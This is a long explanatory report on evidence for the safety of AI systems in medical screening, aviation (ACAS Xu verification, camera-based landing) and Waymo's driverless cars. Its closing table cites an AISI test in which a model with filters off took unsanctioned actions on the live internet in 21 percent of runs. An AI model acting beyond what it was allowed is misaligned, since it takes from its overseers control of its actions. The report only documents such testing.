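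The regulatory argument for 510(k) is that a full trial for every modification would delay improvements and require money and patients to answer questions that earlier trials had settled. The argument is convincing for a new screen layout if the diagnostic software stays the same, but weaker for a retrained model, which may make errors on different patients even if its average accuracy is unchanged.

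A second criticism concerns the evidence. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most studies of AI in eye screening measure diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviews AI assistance in diagnosis, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have had randomised trials.

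Trials of patient outcomes may need to be very large, which is one reason regulators accept less direct evidence. Diabetic retinopathy causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. Roughly 30 million Americans have diabetes, so this is a little under one in 1,000 of them. If an eye test halved that rate, a one-year trial with 10,000 people in each group would have about eight cases of vision loss in the group without the test and four in the group with it, too few to tell the difference from chance. For retinopathy, the FDA could instead rely on existing evidence that early detection and treatment prevent blindness. An accuracy study can show less about whether a test helps patients when the benefit of treating the disease early is less certain.

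Manufacturers have also recalled AI-enabled devices, which critics cite as a sign that some reached the market too early. A recalled device may stay on the market, because the manufacturer may correct it where it is. The FDA grades recalls by the likely harm, and the grade depends on what investigators know at the time. After the Hamilton accident, the FDA put the Therac-25 recall in class II, which covers reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm. In 1987, after more overdoses, it used class I, which covers a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

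Recall counts are a poor measure of how often devices fail, because somebody has to notice and report a problem first. Leveson and Turner cite a 1980s government study that found the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices in hospitals. Congress later required hospitals to report such incidents, but a wrong diagnosis is harder to notice than a burn. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 patients whom the software cleared had the disease. Those 25 results would have looked the same as the correct ones in a doctor's office, and the researchers identified them only because experts had graded separate images.

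### Generative AI and the FDA in late 2026

The existing methods rely on a device having a definable task, such as detecting one disease in one kind of image. Generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests, is harder to test this way. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess, evaluate and monitor them. The paper contains no new requirements, and according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects to keep its existing risk-based approach and issue formal guidance later.

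The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. One measures how independently the device acts, from providing information to carrying out a treatment decision on its own. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Aviation similarly classifies a failure by severity before deciding how much evidence is needed, but the paper's scales, as lawyers have summarised them, include no failure probabilities.

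The FDA considers it impractical to test every input that a generative AI-enabled device might receive. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the alternative, an assessment modelled on the training and credentialing of doctors. The device would first take standardised tests of knowledge, communication and safe behaviour. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside normal care without letting it affect patients. Higher-risk devices might need a clinical trial.

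Good results in a medical exam are weaker evidence of how a language model will behave outside the exam than of how a doctor will. An exam covers only a small part of medicine, and it works for doctors because someone who passes has usually also learned the related skills that it doesn't test. A language model may answer difficult questions correctly and then make a mistake that no qualified doctor would make.

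Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefit and risk before it goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The argument for this is that laboratory tests may not predict performance in a clinic, and a long wait could deprive patients of a useful device. But monitoring protects patients only if it detects failures quickly. If a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, and a hospital has 1,000 conversations a month, the first such failure would take ten months to appear, on average. Staff who relied only on reviewing a random 5 percent of conversations would need about 17 years, on average, to find one. Many hospitals reporting together could find the problem much sooner, provided they all used the same version of the model.

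By October 2026 the FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as competing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two scales but warned that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

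## Neural networks in aircraft

A neural network in an aircraft has to meet the same failure limits as any other part, and its developers need evidence comparable to what DO-178C requires of ordinary software. The FDA could accept an eye test that misses one case in eight because many patients would otherwise have no test, but aviation authorities don't accept higher failure rates for similar reasons in equipment that could destroy an aircraft.

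### Why the software standard does not fit

Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace every piece of code to a written requirement. They can't fully do this for a network that finds runways in camera images. A written requirement can say that the system must find the runway, but nobody can specify in pixels what a runway looks like at dusk or half hidden by trees. Thousands of labelled pictures supply that part of the requirement. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), data determine the behaviour of a learned component, while instructions determine that of an ordinary program. A mislabelled picture or a type of runway missing from the data therefore has the same effect as a wrong requirement, and a code review won't reveal it.

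Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests exercise, is of little use for testing neural networks. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers, so a few images can exercise all of it. A network with random weights would get the same score as a trained one. The learned behaviour is in the weights, which are usually millions of numbers that nobody can interpret one by one.

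### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It takes in the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first computed the best advisory for a very large number of situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

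Testers had earlier run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even if it never failed, these tests would show only that its failure rate is below about two per million encounters. A network may also behave unexpectedly on inputs between the tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to prove properties of the networks for whole ranges of inputs.

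Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal nodes. A node adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is negative:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

If we know which nodes pass on a positive value, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 nodes with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of node states. It searches for an input that violates the property, and during the search it lets some nodes have outputs that don't match their inputs. Consider a network with one input x, two nodes that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that is their sum. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero, then raises the output to 0.5 and the first node to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. That node's input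 is still zero, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second node correctly stays at zero. Every equation now holds, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample, found without trying each state of a node separately. Reluplex does that only when repeated corrections to a node fail. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

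The table shows seven of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked. They proved the other three, each on a single network.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
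| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer in time for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for 1 network |

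The last counterexample was a real fault, in which the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the property was wrong. When a verifier finds a counterexample, an engineer has to decide whether to change the network or the property.

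A proof is much stronger evidence than a test, but it covers only the property it proves. Katz and colleagues proved which advisories the networks give, but left for later work whether following them avoids a collision. They also used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex to save time. They added checks on the rounding error but could not guarantee that every result was sound.

### Why proofs are hard to scale

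Katz and colleagues showed that verifying such properties is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Checking the first property in the table took about 110 hours of computing. A wider input range can also increase the time. In one test of whether small changes to a given input could alter the advisory, Reluplex took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and 4 hours for changes of up to 0.1.

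Verifiers have improved since then. The benchmarks in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between them, have included image classifiers with millions of parameters. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. For large networks, though, tools can normally prove only local properties, such as that slight changes to the pixels of one picture don't change the network's answer.

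More computing power would not remove this restriction, because part of the difficulty is stating the property to be proved. "The intruder is close and directly ahead" can be written as a few inequalities on ACAS Xu's five input numbers, but nobody has a similar set of inequalities for "this picture shows a runway". A developer could prove local robustness for a million pictures and still know little about how the network would handle a picture of another runway.

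### Landing by camera

Developers therefore have to rely on statistics for networks that process images. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight systems, worked out how to do this in two joint projects. The first report, in 2020, used landing guidance as its example. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), first appeared in 2021 and covers spotting other aircraft. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how Daedalean then applied the method to a working landing system for the FAA.

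The two reports propose a "W-shaped" process, which adds steps for data and training to the usual sequence of requirements, design and testing. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and collect separate sets of pictures for training, choosing between models and the final test. Ideally, a different team builds the test set and keeps it from the developers. After training, the developers check the network again on the aircraft's own computer, because converting it for that hardware can change its behaviour. Independent reviewers check whether the data cover the operating conditions, which fills the role that code coverage has in DO-178C.

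In Daedalean's system, one network finds the runway in the camera image. A second estimates six quantities that describe the runway's shape in the image, and an ordinary formula converts these into the aircraft's position. The required level of assurance depends on who uses the result. The table shows how Balduzzi and colleagues classify the main failures on the severity scale described earlier.

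| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance, detected | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, no alert | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, not detected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Assurance level for guidance and monitoring | C | A |

On the airliner scale, the same network would have a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour in one use and 10⁻⁹ in the other. The higher limit is based on the assumption that a pilot flying in daylight and clear weather will look out of the window and notice wrong guidance, even when it seems correct at first. Boeing's analysis of MCAS also relied on the crew to recognise a fault.

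FAA researchers attended two test flights in Florida in March 2021. The system performed well overall but temporarily lost track of the runway on two approaches. On the second flight, it gave slightly wrong guidance because a database contained incorrect data about a runway, a fault that no test of the network would have found.

### What a generalisation bound promises

A network may do well on its training pictures because it has memorised them. A generalisation bound limits how much worse it can be on new ones. It has the form

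P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

where E_in is the average error on the collected data, E_out is the average error over everything the system will meet in operation, and ε is the allowed gap. The last term, δ, is the chance that the collected data were misleading through bad luck.

Some bounds come from theory, based on how complex the network is, but they are usually far too loose. Balduzzi and colleagues mention one that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5 percent on ImageNet, where the measured accuracy was 65 percent. They used bounds based on fresh test data instead, because these are tighter. They calculated that with a million test pictures, the average error would be within about 0.03 of the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, with a one in ten million chance of a misleading sample.

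That last number describes how far to trust the estimate of the average error. It is not a failure rate, so it can't be compared directly with aviation's targets, even though it looks close to them. A network with a small average error could still place the aircraft far from its true position in one picture in 10,000. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve, which would make large errors extremely rare. Their measurements fit the curve well in the middle and depart from it mostly at the extremes, where dangerous errors would be.

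Counting large errors directly avoids the assumption but takes more data. By the rule of three, a million independent pictures without a large error would show a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per picture. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million pictures takes 46 hours of flight at six frames a second, and that 20 people would need six weeks to label them. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ would take 3 billion pictures, or about 139,000 hours of flight and 345 years of labelling at the same pace.

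Even these figures are optimistic, because successive frames are nearly identical. On training approaches, errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames at six frames per second. A million frames would then contain about as much information as 55,000 independent ones, and the margin of 0.03 would grow to about 0.12.

The bound also holds only if the test pictures match what the aircraft will encounter. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of possible aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and had pictures for about 700. Most of the empty cells were situations too dangerous to fly in to collect pictures. They also left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data. EASA's research project on approving machine learning found that developers often do not address whether their data are complete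 and representative, and that few tools exist to help them.

### Filtering successive frames

Daedalean's system uses a Kalman filter to combine the network's estimates from successive images. The filter predicts the aircraft's next position from its recent movement, then combines that prediction with the new estimate, giving less weight to whichever is less certain. One bad image among many good ones therefore has little effect.

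A simplified example shows how much this could help. Suppose that the network is badly wrong on one frame in 1,000, that the guidance becomes dangerous only after four bad frames in a row, and that an approach lasts one minute, or 360 frames. If errors are independent, the chance of a dangerous run is about

360 × (10⁻³)⁴ = 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per approach

A network with a failure rate that testers can easily measure would then meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per approach.

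Now suppose that a bad frame has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another one, which corresponds to a correlation time of about three seconds. The network is still wrong on one frame in 1,000, but its errors come in runs with an average length of ten frames. An approach has about a 3.6 percent chance of containing such a run, and 73 percent of runs last at least four frames. The probability of dangerous guidance is therefore

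0.036 × 0.73 ≈ 0.026 per approach

or one approach in 38, about 70 million times the first result. To get back to 10⁻⁹, the filter would have to withstand about 28 seconds of bad frames, which is almost half the approach.

The correlation was measured for ordinary errors, and large ones may behave differently. They could be briefer, if they come from quirks of the network that vanish when the picture changes slightly. They could also last much longer, because an error caused by low sun or an unfamiliar runway may persist until landing, and averaging will not remove it. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed independent errors when they simulated the filter, and wrote that a complete analysis would have to deal with the correlation.

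### Monitors around the network

A runtime monitor is meant to catch errors that the filter lets through. Daedalean's design includes one that rejects pictures that don't resemble the training data. In tests on real runways and on objects that the first network had mistaken for runways, the monitor had a precision of 98.6 percent and a recall of 96.4 percent. If it missed 1 percent of the dangerous cases in the example, the risk would fall only to about one approach in 3,800. It also cannot detect a wrong answer to a picture that resembles the training data.

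Balduzzi and colleagues therefore consider an independent cross-check necessary for autonomous landing. It could, for example, compare the camera's result with satellite navigation and a measured height, and abort the landing if they disagree. Littlewood and Rushby analysed this arrangement of a complex channel with a simple monitor. In the example with correlated errors, the monitor could miss only one dangerous case in 26 million for the pair to reach 10⁻⁹. Almost all of the safety case would then depend on the monitor. A simple device may achieve this rate, but it has to work in the same fog and on the same wrongly recorded runway as the network, and aborting must still be safe when it acts.

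### Where the rules stand

EASA separates applications by how much authority the machine has. Level 1 covers assistance to people, Level 2 collaboration between people and machines, and Level 3 more autonomous machines (AINonline, *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance*, 2021). EASA published guidance for Level 1 in December 2021 and extended it to Level 2 in March 2024. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at these two levels.

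These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. In its 2024 paper, EASA expects to restrict the use of machine learning in components that need level A or B until there is more experience with it. Daedalean's advisory system, at level C, could therefore fit within the guidance, but the autonomous version could not.

Developers have little detailed instruction even for permitted uses. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. The aviation standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, with ACAS Xu as one of its examples. The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that existing government guidance on AI could not by itself meet the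 strict requirements of safety-critical systems.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap, which creates no requirements, proposes starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

Work on certification has so far concentrated on networks that don't change after approval. EASA's guidance applies to models that are frozen beforehand, and both Delseny and colleagues and Balduzzi and colleagues exclude systems that learn in operation. A developer can retrain a network on the ground, but has to repeat the proofs and tests for each new version. If a network changed itself in flight, the earlier proofs and tests would no longer be valid.

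## Self-driving cars measured against human drivers

Aviation authorities don't yet accept neural networks in an aircraft's most critical systems, but such networks already drive taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American service and has the longest public record of neural networks doing a task in which mistakes can kill people. American regulators have set no target failure rate for these cars, so they are usually compared with human drivers.

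### The miles needed

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than people do. American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance n that the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they match this rate:

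n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to go that far.

A clean record of that length would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To estimate their death rate to within 20 percent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take far longer. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to give testers an 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer.

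Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's fleet now drives about 100 million miles in six months, and at that rate could drive 275 million in about 16 months. But it drives those miles after release, with paying passengers, so their conclusion still holds.

The requirement for billions of miles applies to small improvements. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also objected that such estimates from RAND (Kalra and Paddock's institute), Mobileye and Volvo relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For cars that cause 80 percent fewer deaths than people, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, since even cars that caused no deaths would have to drive 275 million to show that they are safer. An exact calculation shows that cars with 80 percent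 fewer deaths would have about an 87 percent chance of causing no more than two deaths in 580 million miles, few enough to show that they are safer than people.

### The human rate in aviation's units

At 25 mph, the human death rate becomes

1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile × 25 miles per hour ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or one death in 3.7 million hours of driving. This is about three times the 10⁻⁷ per hour that British regulators once budgeted for all of an airliner's systems together. Ordinary driving is therefore closer to aviation's standards than the 10⁻⁹ limit for a single failure condition suggests.

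The comparison is still rough. Kalra and Paddock assumed 25 mph for a test fleet, and the hourly rate would double at 50 mph. The road figure counts deaths, while the aviation figure counts accidents, each of which may kill hundreds of people. Road deaths also include those caused by drunkenness, bad weather and worn tyres, whereas the airliner budget covered only failures of the aircraft's systems. The comparison also sets a measured rate for human drivers against a design limit for aircraft.

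### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the reductions in crashes that Waymo publishes, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human figures.

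| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The reduction in serious crashes is the largest but also the least certain, because it is based on only three crashes. Two more would have lowered the reduction to 91 percent.

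Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction in rear-end collisions was only 48 percent.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) suggests why. It reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which a car can do little to prevent. In another 24, someone ran into the Waymo from a different direction.

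Some of Waymo's mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Apparently neither vehicle touched the Waymo. If so, the crash would fall outside the company's comparison, which includes only crashes involving contact with its car. Waymo applies this rule because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact.

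### How Waymo built the human baseline

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

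Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo knows only its own cars' mileage, so its rate is like the single driver's. Comparing that rate with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look worse than it is, since an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

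Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for crashes that are not reported to police, which a federal estimate puts at about 32 percent of all injury crashes. Without that correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

The size of Waymo's advantage also depends on the city. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's reduction is therefore 90 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix, mostly because the human rates differ. If the Phoenix benchmark were used everywhere, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 66 percent lower. Errors in the human benchmarks could change the size of the advantage considerably, but they would have to be very large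 to remove it.

Waymo's cars are newer than most people's, but this explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles.

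### Criticism of the comparison

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that a driverless taxi has one fewer person in it to injure, and sometimes has nobody in it at all (The Verge Today, 2026). Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Airbag deployments are the better evidence against the objection, because they show the same 82 percent reduction as injuries but don't depend on how many people were in the car.

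The group also pointed out that Waymo had driven only about 0.004 percent as far as Americans drive in a year. Waymo answers that statistical confidence depends on the number of crashes and the size of the difference, and hardly at all on its share of national driving. This is correct for injuries, where the difference between 183 crashes and about 1,024 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't settle the comparison for deaths.

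Most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, although several of the papers have passed peer review. Companies must file the crash reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and anyone can download the data to repeat the analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and people. Its results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but because it doesn't use mileage, it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

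### Deaths

At the national human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

People have also died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include such cases, as the human figures do. One death raises the distance needed for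 95 percent confidence to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 580 million.

At its recent pace, Waymo would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027. The comparison would also need a different rate for human drivers, since the national rate includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles.

By then the software would have changed many times. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions. It argues that smaller samples would show less and that studies of automatic braking also combine different products. The combined miles are a reasonable basis for judging what the service has done so far, but they are weaker evidence about the next version, which would start again from zero under Littlewood's conservative rule.

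### One fault in every car

When a person misreads a road sign, other drivers usually read it correctly, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is normally present in all of them. In an early example, two Waymos in Phoenix crashed into the same truck within minutes of each other, according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024). Later recalls covered much or all of the fleet.

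| Recall | Cars | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,212 | Minor crashes with obstacles in the road |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passing school buses that had stopped with lights flashing |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into standing water on faster roads |
| June 2026 | Almost 3,900 | Entering closed construction zones on freeways |
| November 2026 | 3,871 | Driving in closed freeway lanes, mishandling manual traffic control |

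Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) covers the 2025 obstacle recall and the flooding recall, and The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes the two recalls in November. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that regulators estimated 100 percent of the cars in the flooding recall had the defect. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports the same estimate for the construction-zone recall. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened investigations into the school-bus problem, the latter after about 20 incidents in Austin. NHTSA also opened an investigation of the Cybercab, made by Waymo's competitor Tesla, one day after its launch in Austin.

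The construction-zone fault also shows how hard it can be to verify a repair. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026, recalled the cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department noted that the cars had done this despite the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

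Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents in November caused no collisions or injuries. They therefore add nothing to the injury figures, although the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to the workers in those zones. A good average can hide such a weakness. Suppose a fleet is 80 percent safer than people on 99 percent of its miles but ten times as dangerous on the other 1 percent. Overall it would still be about 70 percent safer:

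0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.3 of the human rate

The FAA's method would be more likely to expose this, because it limits the probability of each catastrophic failure condition separately.

Shared software also lets a company change how a whole fleet drives faster than anyone could retrain the same number of human drivers. After a car drove into a flooded road on April 20, 2026, Waymo restricted the fleet and had an interim update on all 3,791 affected cars that same day.

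### What the network contributes

Waymo's crash rates are for its whole service, which combines neural networks with detailed maps, several kinds of sensor, operating limits and people who can help remotely. Its published data don't show how safe the networks would be alone or exactly how much each part contributes to safety.

The other parts of a self-driving car may have to compensate for many mistakes by its image-recognition network, as a rough calculation shows. Human drivers travel 3.7 million hours per death, and in that time a camera taking ten pictures a second would take about 130 billion. A network that misread only one picture in a million would make about 130,000 mistakes. For the car to match human drivers, only about one of these mistakes could cause a death. The system can keep the others from being fatal by comparing successive pictures, checking the camera against other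 sensors, or driving slowly enough that the mistake does not matter.

Extra sensors help when one sensor is broken or can't detect a hazard, but not when the car makes a bad decision about something it has detected. In the flooding recall, a car could detect the water, slow down and then drive into it anyway.

Maps and operating limits reduce the number of situations the networks have to handle. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The cities in Waymo's data have little or no snow, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. After its cars mishandled floods, Waymo's immediate response included tightening its weather limits and changing its maps. These changes keep cars away from floods but do not make the networks better at handling them.

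In unusual situations, a car can also request information from a remote worker. Waymo says that the car remains autonomous and that an outside audit found its programme consistent with industry best practice. It also says this help is part of why it could expand safely. Its crash rates therefore can't show how the cars would perform without it.

For these reasons, the figures are good evidence about Waymo's service in the conditions where it now operates, but weak evidence about neural networks in general. Assessing the service in a snowy city would require new evidence, even if the software were the same.

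### At least as safe as a human

The simplest standard for a self-driving car is that it should be at least as safe as a human driver. The argument for it is that people are already dying on the roads. If every car in America had been self-driving in 2013 and had caused 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers did, about 3,300 people would have lived. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that found that releasing cars slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

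The human death rate depends on which drivers are counted. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or asleep. Alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock, although it doesn't necessarily cause all of them. Excluding those crashes would lower the human rate to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, assuming the total mileage stayed almost the same. Showing that self-driving cars match that rate would take about 470 million miles without a death.

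An accident in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how the choice affects a single case. A child ran into the road near a school from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo hit the child, causing minor injuries. According to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph and that a human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful person might already have been driving more slowly. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school and the other children nearby.

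Some people want a stricter standard than matching human drivers. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving cars "need to be held to a higher standard". One reason is that many cars share the same software, so a bad update could make thousands of them dangerous at once. Another is that pedestrians bear part of the risk without choosing to ride. Human driving has also become safer. Deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a self-driving car that only matched the 1994 rate would have been well below the human standard by 2013.

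The argument for early release is strongest when the cars replace worse driving and their makers find and correct faults quickly. Supporting early release doesn't mean accepting every known weakness of a car that is safer on average. California let Waymo continue on surface streets, where its record is strong, but barred it from freeways until it could show it had corrected the problem. Such a limit keeps most of the benefit of early release while requiring more evidence where the cars have repeatedly failed.

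## Measured error rates of neural networks, by order of magnitude

Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles to measure how often its cars are in crashes that injure people. Developers of other neural networks usually test them on far fewer cases and find far higher error rates. The table below lists errors from most to least frequent.

The figures for research work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The figures for unsanctioned actions come from *Incident Report* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. The other rows use figures from the medical trials, the National Academies and Waymo.

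| Error rate | Task and system | Date | Counted per | Harmful or merely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Research work of 4–8 human hours, OpenAI's agents | October 2026 | Task | Merely wrong or unfinished |
| 54% | Research work of 2–4 human hours, OpenAI's agents | October 2026 | Task | Merely wrong or unfinished |
| 21% | Unsanctioned action on the live internet, Mythos 5 with filters off | July 2026 | Test run | Potentially harmful |
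| 20% | Breast cancer missed at screening, radiologists with AI | 2026 | Cancer | Potentially harmful |
| 13% | Diabetic retinopathy missed, IDx-DR | 2018 | Patient with the disease | Potentially harmful |
| 5% | Wrong label on ImageNet, a very good classifier | 2025 | Photograph | Merely wrong |
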